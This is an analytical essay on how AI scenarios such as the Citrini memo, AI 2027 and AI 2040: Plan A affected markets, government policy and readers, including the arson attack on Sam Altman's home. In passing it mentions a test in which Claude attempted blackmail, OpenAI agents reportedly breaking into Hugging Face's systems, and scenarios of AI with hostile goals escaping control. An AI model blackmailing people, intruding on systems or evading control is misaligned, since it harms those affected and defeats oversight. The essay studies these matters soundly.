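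The argument about spending is a fair objection to a scenario, because if it is right, the story could not happen. The job advertisements matter less, though they are relevant because the story's first layoffs begin in early 2026. But Flight also mocked the idea that anyone could infer job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack. If he meant the authors, he attributed to them a certainty that their preface disclaims, but he may have meant the investors who sold.

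### How much of the fall the memo caused

For weeks, investors had been selling shares of companies that AI might hurt. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) described the trend nine days before the memo, and Wittenstein and Vlastelica's *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (2026) did so two days later. President Trump was also replacing tariffs that the Supreme Court had just struck down, and investors were worried about a possible attack on Iran.

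On the same Monday, the AI company Anthropic released a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Shares in IBM, which sells the large computers that run much of the world's COBOL software, fell 13.2 per cent, their worst day since 2000. City AM attributes the fall to Anthropic's announcement, but *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) lists it among the falls that followed the memo. A tally of the memo's damage based on press reports may therefore include losses that had another cause.

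Reports also disagree about when the selling began. NDTV Profit says it began when the market opened, which would fit traders having read the memo over the weekend. But FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) describes a mid-afternoon fall and says people "suddenly cited" the memo to explain it, although the memo was already widely known. If the selling began in the afternoon, traders may have sold for another reason and used the memo as a convenient explanation.

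An event study could help settle the question. In such a study, researchers estimate how a share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and treat any difference around a particular date as the effect of that day's news. Nobody appears to have published one on the memo, but *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers the same days. It examines how 31 companies responded to Anthropic's news, with 24 February as the central date. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

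| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight firms that service old computer systems | −6.4% | −0.9% |
| Sixteen banks, insurers and payment firms | −2.6% | +0.3% |

The figures are average returns relative to seven large software and infrastructure companies. Almost all of the fall disappears without 23 February. Investors were reacting to both the memo and the COBOL tool that day, so the study cannot separate their effects. The firms that service old systems fell most, which suggests that Anthropic's news mattered to them. However, Citrini had named both American Express, which is in the financial group, and ServiceNow, which is in the comparison group. If the memo pushed down ServiceNow, it also lowered the benchmark, which hid part of the memo's effect on the other firms.

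A better study would compare the companies in the memo with similar companies that Citrini did not mention. DoorDash would be a good case, because a COBOL tool does not obviously threaten food delivery. DoorDash still fell, so the memo probably hurt at least some of the companies it named. The case for blaming the memo for most of the fall in the whole market is much weaker. That same afternoon, DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling, before anyone could have known whether it was.

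### Why someone might sell after reading the label

Investors who mistook the memo for a forecast had a reason to sell, but so did some who understood that it was a scenario. Suppose an investor thinks that a crisis like the one in the memo would take a third off the value of her shares, and that it has a 2 per cent chance of happening. The memo describes a chain of causes she had not considered, and she raises her estimate to 5 per cent. She still thinks the crisis is unlikely, but the expected value of her shares has fallen by about 1 per cent, roughly as much as the S&P 500 fell, so she sells.

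Van Geelen's own odds for the scenario could also have alarmed readers, despite the label. The preface gives no probability and refers only to "left tail risks". Van Geelen later told Bloomberg that he had tried hard to prove the scenario wrong but could not put its chance at zero, according to SBS's *'AI 공포' 보고서 낸 리서치 대표 "시장 반응에 놀랐다"*. An online summary of the Odd Lots podcast episode *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026) gives the odds as 10 to 15 per cent. If that summary is accurate, an investor who had given the crisis a 2 per cent chance would have had reason to worry more.

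Another investor might think the memo is nonsense but expect it to frighten other people. She sells on Monday morning and buys the shares back more cheaply on Tuesday. A label addressed to her would make no difference, because she is betting on how others will react. Many people doing this could have caused the fall and the quick recovery, but the recovery does not show that they did, because the whole market rose on Tuesday.

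There is little evidence that investors misread the label. DePorre noted that the memo was clearly labeled as not a prediction, but thought it had frightened people anyway. Most professional investors who read the memo probably understood what kind of text it was, and some still sold. In that case the label informed readers but could not prevent a fall in prices.

Whether the fall in prices was harmful depends on why people sold. If the memo alerted investors to a real risk they had neglected, lower prices were a reasonable correction. If people sold only because they expected others to sell, anyone who panicked on Monday and bought back on Tuesday afternoon lost money needlessly.

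### What a label cannot undo

Readers can understand and remember the label, yet still change their expectations after reading the scenario. Carroll's students knew that they were only imagining an election result, but imagining it affected whom they expected to win. Carroll was not testing disclaimers, and investors may be more careful than students. However, his result gives authors reason to doubt that "not a prediction" will cancel out the effect of 7,000 vivid words.

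The 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds* is poor evidence that people ignore labels, because media historians dispute that it caused a mass panic. Krugman writes that the programme occasionally reminded listeners it was a drama, and that thousands of Americans panicked anyway. The dispute over his account might even be a reason to doubt other dramatic stories about gullible audiences, such as the story that a blog post cost the stock market $200 billion.

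However many people the broadcast frightened, anyone who tuned in between two reminders heard a news report about Martians with nothing to mark it as fiction. A screenshot from the middle of a scenario similarly lacks the label "not a prediction".

### How the label fared in the retelling

At first, outlets tended to repeat the Citrini label. City AM and Literary Hub quoted it, and OODA Loop kept it when reposting the preface because it is part of a paragraph rather than a separate notice that could be left out.

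Some coverage described the memo as a forecast even when it quoted the label. City AM quotes the label, then writes that the memo "projects" unemployment of 10.2 per cent. Literary Hub also quotes it, and later refers to Citrini's "predictions". Krugman calls the memo a scenario but twice writes that it "predicts" something. Lichtenberg describes Citrini as predicting "a bloodbath in private credit", and NDTV Profit put the word "prediction" in the headline of an interview with van Geelen.

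Some of this is only loose English. People say that a novel "predicts" the mobile phone without supposing that its author was making a forecast. But someone who sees only NDTV Profit's headline will be told that the scenario is a prediction. The label "not a prediction" may also invite the mistake, because it rules out the most familiar word without giving reporters another verb to use. Authors can supply one by writing "this memo imagines" or "this memo tests".

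### Choices of form

Writing a scenario as a document from the future makes it vivid and forces the authors to decide what happened and when. James Folta, who wrote the Literary Hub article, doubted that Citrini's points would have had the same force without the fictional world. But writing in the past tense means leaving out "might". The memo's narrators report an unemployment figure that came out "this morning", and a copy of that sentence without its date is false news. Citrini returned to the present only at the end, but an author can keep the form and do so at the start of each section, with a sentence such as "In our story, it is now 2027".

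Real company names make a story easier to check. Krugman could assess the passage on DoorDash because he knew how the company makes money, which he could not have done for an invented firm. But the companies' employees and shareholders did not agree to be examples, and nervous investors who see a real name know exactly what to sell. One compromise is to use real names for facts about the present and invented names for what happens later, as AI 2027 does with its leading AI company. Readers will often guess which company the author means, but nobody can circulate a made-up profit warning under its real name. Using the names of real news agencies is harder to justify, because crediting an imaginary headline to Bloomberg adds nothing to the economic argument and makes a screenshot much more convincing.

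A year in the title makes a scenario easier to remember and gives readers a date by which to judge it. But people often repeat the title without the text, as happened with AI 2027. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" sounds like the name of a historical event. "What if AI agents replaced office workers by 2028?" would have been more accurate, though fewer people would probably have clicked on it.

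Charts help readers see how large an imagined change is and whether the numbers fit together, but they also look like data. An author can draw real figures as a solid line that stops on the day of publication, then continue with imagined figures as a dashed line in another colour. The word "imagined" should be beside the dashed line, because people who copy a chart often crop out the caption.

The best place for a label depends on how people will pass the scenario on.

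| Where the label is | In a copied passage | In a screenshot | In a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | Only if the passage includes the preface | Rarely | Only if the presenter mentions it |
| Title | Only if the title is copied too | Only on the first page | Usually, if the presenter gives the title |
| Inside each chart or invented headline | With that chart or headline | Yes | Yes, if it appears on screen |
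| In the story's own sentences | Often | Often | Only if the presenter keeps the wording |

Putting labels in all four places would spoil most stories. The title and the charts matter most, because people see them without choosing to read the scenario. After that, an author should label the passages that would be most alarming on their own. In the Citrini memo, these would include the opening paragraph and the headlines about ServiceNow and Mastercard.

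### A weak label rewritten

Citrini's label was "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." It is honest and prominent, but it doesn't tell readers how likely the authors think the story is or which parts they invented. A stronger version might read as follows. The odds and the statement about shares are made up for the purpose of illustration:

> **We imagined this crisis to test how the economy would cope.** In our story, AI agents replace millions of office workers by June 2028 and a financial crash follows. We think there is about a 1 in 10 chance of a crash like this by the end of 2028. We invented every event, chart and headline dated after 22 February 2026. The companies are examples of types of business, and we have no private information about them. We do not stand to gain if their shares fall. If you have room for only one sentence, we suggest: "The authors imagine an AI-driven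 crash in 2028 and give it about a 1 in 10 chance."

The label's first sentence gives reporters two verbs, and its last gives them a summary that includes the odds. But the label is much longer than "not a prediction", and many readers will stop after the bold type. It might even have caused more selling, because a one-in-ten chance of a crash is frightening, while "not a prediction" is vague enough to be soothing. An author should still publish the figure, because readers who sell in response to it are at least reacting to what she believes.

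She can test the label before release by giving the draft to 200 people, half with the short label and half with the long one, and asking each of them how likely the authors think this crash is and how likely they themselves think it is. The first question measures misreading and the second measures persuasion. If the average answer to the first is 40 per cent with the short label and 15 per cent with the long one, and the answers to the second are the same in both groups, the long label has corrected most of the misreading without making the story less persuasive. She should also show a third group only a screenshot of the most frightening page, since some readers will see nothing else.

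## Weighing the effect on policy and on rivalry between states

Most people who read a scenario can do little about the future it describes, but a few run governments. AI 2027 might lead these readers to prepare for a danger they had overlooked, encourage a rivalry that makes the danger worse, or have no effect on them. Officials read many documents that they never act on, and they often cite a text to support decisions they have already made. Evidence that an official read or cited a scenario therefore does not show that it changed the official's mind.

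### What officials did with AI 2027

The best-documented reader in government is JD Vance, the American vice president. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a New York Times podcast on 15 May (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). In an episode that RealClearReligion listed six days later (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025), Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

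Vance gave no title, though he almost certainly meant AI 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is suitably careful, saying only that he "appeared to reference" it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is less careful, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance name-checked the scenario.

Douthat then asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, according to *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong forum discussion that reproduces the exchange. He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He had apparently read a story in which a race with China ends in human extinction, and the race still seemed to him a reason not to pause, though he did not rule a pause out.

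A month later, members of Congress discussed loss of control at a hearing on competition with China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to an account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". A Republican, Neal Dunn, asked about a test in which Anthropic's AI system Claude had attempted blackmail.

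Committee members could have asked these questions without reading AI 2027. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified at the same hearing that it might be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark, 2025), so anyone who left with the year 2027 in mind could have got it from him. Another witness, Beall (2025), supposed that the members were numb to the countless headlines about America's AI race with China.

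The idea of an AI race was also older than the scenario. In November 2024, five months before AI 2027 appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the government build AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which an executive who had argued this for years told the newly inaugurated President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race", which Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises for treating AI as a contest with a single winner. The plan came out three months after AI 2027, but it also followed a great deal of lobbying.

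Marcus nevertheless claims that the United States has built its "entire national policy" around the belief that AGI is close. He thinks the White House is guided by podcasters who were enthusiastic about AI 2027, and that many of the scenario's talking points appealed to people in Washington. Ideas could plausibly reach the White House this way, although Vance said he had read the paper and had not listened to the podcast. Marcus does not identify any decision that officials would have made differently without the scenario.

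Marcus does report that when Kokotajlo moved his dates later, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. If so, AI 2027 may have made at least one official less willing to believe the next warning, which should worry scenario authors.

### How a story about a race could come true

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. The danger comes from how each side responds to what it believes about the other.

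Suppose the United States and China each plan a year of safety testing for a new AI system, and neither is trying to beat the other. American officials read a story in which China is only six months behind and is about to steal their best model. As a precaution, they cut the testing to six months. Chinese officials notice the new schedule, take it for an attempt to win, and cut their own testing to four months. When American intelligence agencies report this, the officials conclude that the story was right, although China is now racing only because they acted on the story.

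It was enough for the American officials to think a race somewhat more likely than before, even if they read the story correctly and did not believe it. The invented scores below show how good each outcome would be for one government, with 10 as the best.

| What this government does | If its rival is cautious | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It is cautious | 10 | 0 |
| It races, and expects to control its AI | 8 | 4 |
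| It races, and fears losing control of its AI | 6 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is cautious, caution is worth 10*p* on average. For a government that expects to control its AI, racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*, so caution is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. At 75 per cent, caution is worth 7.5 and racing is worth 7. If a story about a race lowers the government's estimate of *p* to 60 per cent, caution is worth 6 and racing is worth 6.4, so racing becomes the better choice.

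A government that fears losing control would do better to be cautious even then. If *p* is the chance that its rival is cautious, racing is worth 1 + 5*p* to it. At 60 per cent, racing is worth 4 and caution is worth 6. It would prefer caution whenever it put that chance above 20 per cent.

AI 2027 could push a reader both toward racing China and toward caution, because it depicts a determined Chinese rival and a loss of control that kills nearly everyone. Its effect on policy depends on which of these makes the stronger impression. Vance's answer suggests he was thinking mostly about the outcome that scores zero in the table, in which America is cautious and China is not.

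In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the supposed race towards decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If China really is racing to build superintelligence, keeping quiet about it will not make anyone safer, but the evidence that it is racing looks weaker than much of the talk in Washington suggests. Critics of the congressional commission complained that its report did not support the claim. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy centres on applying AI, for example in manufacturing, where it already has an advantage.

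### Warning or encouragement

The AI Futures Project anticipated the charge in a footnote to AI 2027, quoted in the LessWrong discussion. The group observes that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". It hopes the events in the story will not happen, and the story was meant to make them less likely.

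The blogger SE Gyges replies that the AI Futures Project's intention matters less than how people have received its story. He thinks most have taken it as a warning about competition with China, and he blames the plot. In the story, China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026, his spies plan to steal the leading American company's model, and members of his party discuss invading Taiwan. Gyges also points out that Chinese AI always turns out to have dangerous goals, while American AI might not. A reader can therefore conclude that the safest course is for America to win.

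Another participant, who signs as S.K., answers that who builds superintelligence first matters much less in the story than whether it shares human goals. This is a fair reading of the "race" ending, which is as bad for Americans as for anyone else. The "slowdown" ending supports Gyges better, because America slows down a little and still comes out ahead.

A commenter calls Gyges's view of the Vance interview uncharitable. American policymakers had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, so "we must beat China" was how they approached any new technology. The commenter thinks the warning had some success, because the vice president treated a pause as conceivable. The point about timing is a good one. Most people in Washington already believed in the race, so AI 2027 could do little to convince them of it, but the possibility of losing control was less familiar. The same may not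 be true of readers in Beijing. A Chinese official might learn from AI 2027 that well-connected Americans expect China to steal their technology, and prepare for an American response.

Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards his critics. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he described an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks that the group's work inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. Ngo would prefer to deny that the race can be won, because nobody wins if the country that finishes first loses control of its AI. Kokotajlo said the group had wanted to start from what policymakers already believed and then show them a way out. But he conceded of Ngo that "maybe he's right about that".

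Kokotajlo also regrets a related weakness in the group's later scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, in which almost nothing important happens until America and China make a deal. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, since it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. An official could cite the published version to argue that America should wait for China, an argument that opponents of regulation already make.

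Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post similarly defends safety rules by arguing that they would not make America lose the race. This argument may well persuade someone who cares mainly about winning, but making it means accepting that a safety rule is justified only if America can still win.

### Telling the two effects apart

We can't use later events to judge whether the warning worked, because the scenario may have influenced them. A scenario that helped bring about an agreement to slow down would look like a bad forecast, since no race followed, while one that helped speed up the race would make its authors look prescient.

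Particular policies can be just as ambiguous. A minister who wants to win the race will support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and so will one who wants a longer lead so that American companies can spend more time on safety. To tell the two ministers apart, we would need to know what they do with the lead.

An experiment could separate the effects on individual readers. Researchers might give some congressional staff the original AI 2027, others an edited version in which the leading company's only rivals are American, and a control group neither. Everyone would then estimate how likely it is that China is racing and that America will lose control of its AI, and say how many months of testing they would require before a very powerful system is released. If readers of the original required less testing than readers of the edited version, the Chinese plot would be doing harm. If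 they still required more than the control group, the scenario as a whole would be making people more careful.

This would not show how the same staff behave when their employer faces an election, and nobody can run the experiment on the leaders of China. The best evidence about real decisions would be internal drafts and memos. For example, a memo might show that a ministry added six months of testing to a plan a week after somebody circulated the scenario, and cite the scenario as the reason. Governments usually release such documents years later, if at all.

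It is easy to give a scenario too much credit for events that follow it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after Plan A was published in July 2026, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He found this encouraging but did not claim that his scenario was responsible. That same month, people had learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which probably alarmed them more than any story could.

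### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics also say that scenarios draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday for this reason. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in the run-up to the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, people in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament discussed the risk of extinction.

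In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on the public with three online survey experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some saw no headlines, and the rest saw five, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

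Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

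| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the figures for immediate harm is negative, and all of them would be if the charge were right. In May, participants who had read about existential risks thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. With the correction, this result just misses the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.051). The larger June study did not replicate it. In June, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

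These results count against the simplest version of the "finite pool of worry" that Agar and Vilaça describe, because reading about extinction did not reliably make people less worried about bias or lost jobs. But the survey measured attitudes, and respondents can rate both dangers as serious. It did not measure how governments divide their money or how legislators divide their time, and any hour a legislator spends on rogue AI is unavailable for biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also tested headlines, and 50 pages of fiction might have a different effect.

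The claim about legislators comes from writers such as Bareis and colleagues, who think talk of existential risk has created "political lock-in effects". They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. A year later, the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for such warnings, to chair a group drafting its code of practice for AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped to draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

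This evidence shows that governments gave attention to existential risk, but not that they gave less to present harms. To show that, we would need to compare the hours, staff and money that governments gave to each before and after. Bareis and colleagues also attribute the idea's influence partly to the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vance. This is odd, because Transformer quotes an essay in which Andreessen opposes AI safety regulation and calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Worrying about a rival's AI and worrying about an uncontrollable AI can lead to opposite policies, so we should count them separately.

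Extinction stories may also be too weak to displace other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that existential messages have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation and another author works for the Centre for Future Generations, which publishes AI scenarios, so they have a professional interest in what persuades the public.

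### Guarding an official scenario and a campaigning one

When a government publishes a scenario, foreign diplomats may treat it as a sign of what that government plans to do, a problem that think tanks don't have. The Government Office for Science says that its report on AI in 2030 is not government policy, which gives a Chinese embassy reason not to read the Take-Off scenario as a British plan. The statement does little to stop a British official from quoting Take-Off in an argument for a bigger budget, as if the office thought it likely.

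The authors of Plan A do want governments to act on what they wrote, so they call it a recommendation. The label seems to have worked quite well. Semafor told readers that the group was advocating cooperation between America and China, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, repeats the label before criticising the plan. (Semafor was less accurate about AI 2027, which it summarised as a prediction that humanity "doesn't make it", leaving out the ending in which humanity does.)

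Critics objected to Plan A's politics. Semafor thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders suddenly set aside greed and self-interest. Friedman argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He notes that the authors individually gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that by their own analysis the deal would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan also assumed that politicians would see AI and China as a single problem. He thought most politicians saw two separate problems and might prefer to take over the AI companies.

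Friedman's objection is strong when applied to America's choices, because Plan A stipulates them. The exercise can still be useful, just as a patient may want to know what an operation would involve before deciding whether to have it. The authors also give the scenario low odds, which is a reason not to count on it. On LessWrong, a critic of the AI Futures Project complained that Plan A was only half a deal, because it explains how countries would monitor each other's computing but not how they would make decisions. One of the project's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement.

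A recommendation can do more serious harm if a government adopts only part of it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under Plan A the world might build up to a hundred times more computing power than it had when the deal began. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has compared this extra computing power to dry tinder. Kokotajlo's group guesses that ten times more computing power would make AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times more would make it roughly ten times faster. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume at that speed.

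Plan A therefore calls for every new data centre to have a switch with which either America or China could destroy it. It also suggests a cruder method, in which America would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. A government that allowed the construction but rejected the switches would be following much of Plan A, and might end up worse off than if it had ignored the plan.

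That kind of selective reading is likely. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi expects most people to know the plan only as a few sentences. He predicts that they will talk most about slowing down, then about a deal with China and monitoring computing power, and then about destroying computing power. The plan could reduce the risk by including the condition in the recommendation itself: "Do not build the extra data centres unless both sides can switch them off."

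### Declaring interests

Officials also need to know who is advising them. The introduction to AI 2027 lists its authors' backgrounds, including that Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and that Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Larsen's background is relevant even though the group says the scenario is not a recommendation, because a forecaster who has campaigned for AI laws might find it easier to imagine a future in which they are necessary.

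Past employment is harder to interpret. Gyges reads AI 2027 as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, partly because in one ending the government gives the leading company its competitors' computing power. Marcus thinks such stories are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since they suggest that AGI is imminent. S.K. points out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he was worried about safety. A former employee may be loyal to a company, hostile to it or neither, and readers can't tell which from the company's name alone. It would help them more to know whether the authors still own shares in an AI company, who pays for their work, and which laws they are trying to get passed.

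Alexander disclosed his part in Plan A to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He says there that the scenario contains some of his writing, but that he is not listed as a co-author because he wrote less of it than of AI 2027 and wanted to discuss it with less "PR blowback". He also says that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology that the plan requires. Nothing suggests that he profits from this. Still, an official who saw only the list of co-authors would not learn that someone who helped write the plan also helps direct money to organisations developing technology for it.

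Authors should be equally open about where their policy leads. Alexander reports that the group put its ideas about dividing up the galaxies in an epilogue and a supplement, rather than the main text, because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find them too strange. That is reasonable if a government could sign the deal with China without taking a view on those ideas. But the main text should include the plan's proposal to give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons in about 2040, because knowing about it might change a president's decision about the first step.

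## Fear, fatalism and violence among readers

Officials have staff to help them interpret a scenario, but most people read one alone and can do little about the future it describes. Many readers may feel anxious for a while. Others may conclude that nothing they do matters, or change their plans. A tiny number of people have threatened or attacked someone over AI, and these cases have received most of the attention.

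### Anxiety and fatalism

Polls show that many people dislike AI, but they are little evidence of how many are seriously distressed by it. An NBC News poll cited in Angelo's (2026) *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* found that 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* mentions another survey, in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. Someone can hold both opinions and still feel calm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* attributes most of the public's pessimism to more immediate concerns, such as automation at work.

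In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) recalls that a friend who reports on arts and culture asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The warning had reached someone who doesn't follow technology, though it is unclear from the anecdote how worried the friend was or whether she was half joking.

Researchers could measure how a particular scenario affects readers' anxiety by randomly assigning volunteers to read either the scenario or an equally long story about something else. Everyone would complete the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire that doctors use, before reading, the next day and a month later. The one-month result would matter most, because horror films also frighten people briefly. The researchers would probably exclude anyone with a serious anxiety disorder for safety, so the study might miss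 the readers whom the scenario would harm most.

Fatalism should be considered separately from fear, because a frightened reader may still write to her representative, while a fatalist thinks that would be pointless. A scenario can encourage fatalism by following a single plot in which each disaster leads to the next, which makes the ending feel inevitable. AI 2027 partly avoids this by splitting into two endings, but a small committee chooses between them, which may not comfort an ordinary reader.

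Misreading a date could also lead someone to make a bad decision about her own life. Suppose a student who will graduate at the end of 2028 is thinking of leaving university to earn money while she still can. She values the degree at 100 if ordinary careers still exist when she graduates and at 0 if they don't, and she values leaving now at 50 either way. She should therefore stay if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that ordinary careers will still exist then.

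If the student takes a title containing the year 2027 as a firm forecast, she will leave. But the imaginary forecaster whose most likely year was 2027 gave only a 33 per cent chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. Even if the student assumes that every ordinary career would end once that happened, staying is worth 67. Another student with different values might reasonably leave after reading the odds correctly. An author can't advise each student, but can point out that her own odds include a large chance of a future in which people need qualifications and pensions.

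### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that at about 3.30 a.m. on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. They say he then travelled about three miles to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

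The man faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges could bring 19 years to life in prison. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two federal charges, for attempting to destroy property with explosives and for possessing an unregistered firearm.

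Prosecutors allege that he planned the attack for weeks and went to California to kill Altman. They say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. His lawyers blame a mental health crisis. They say he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The judge who refused him bail in May accepted that he might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public.

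On 8 July the court heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which would suspend the prosecution while he receives treatment. His lawyer said the defence was not seeking this for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The prosecution's account was still an allegation in July, as the preliminary hearing to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial was scheduled for 19 August.

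Both sides' explanations could be partly right. A man can be ill and still have a political motive, and illness might explain why he acted on a fear that many people share.

Nobody has shown that AI 2027 or any other particular scenario led to the attack, but the man had taken part in online discussions about AI risk. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI, a separate group that has protested at OpenAI's offices, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

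We can't tell from these messages whether campaigners' language influenced him or whether he sought them out because he was already afraid. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, and adds that political violence over many issues has become more common in America, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* reported no clear trend of AI-related violence. The incidents that people group together also differ considerably. That month, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. A research group at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Someone could make such threats out of anger about electricity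 bills, without having heard of superintelligence. Axios also counted a shooting near Altman's home two days after the fire as a second attack on him, but OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated to him.

A case from November 2025 is more closely connected to the fear of extinction. OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and has always been committed to nonviolence.

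### Whether warnings make violence foreseeable

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks violence of this kind is a predictable result of telling people that extinction is imminent. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, said more cautiously that some of the public conversation was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences".

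Abrams (2026) explains in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* how apocalyptic beliefs might lead to violence. People who think the world is about to end may accept greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, finds such beliefs in the Islamic State, among white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and in the writings of Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people he associated with modern technology. She also discusses the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat.

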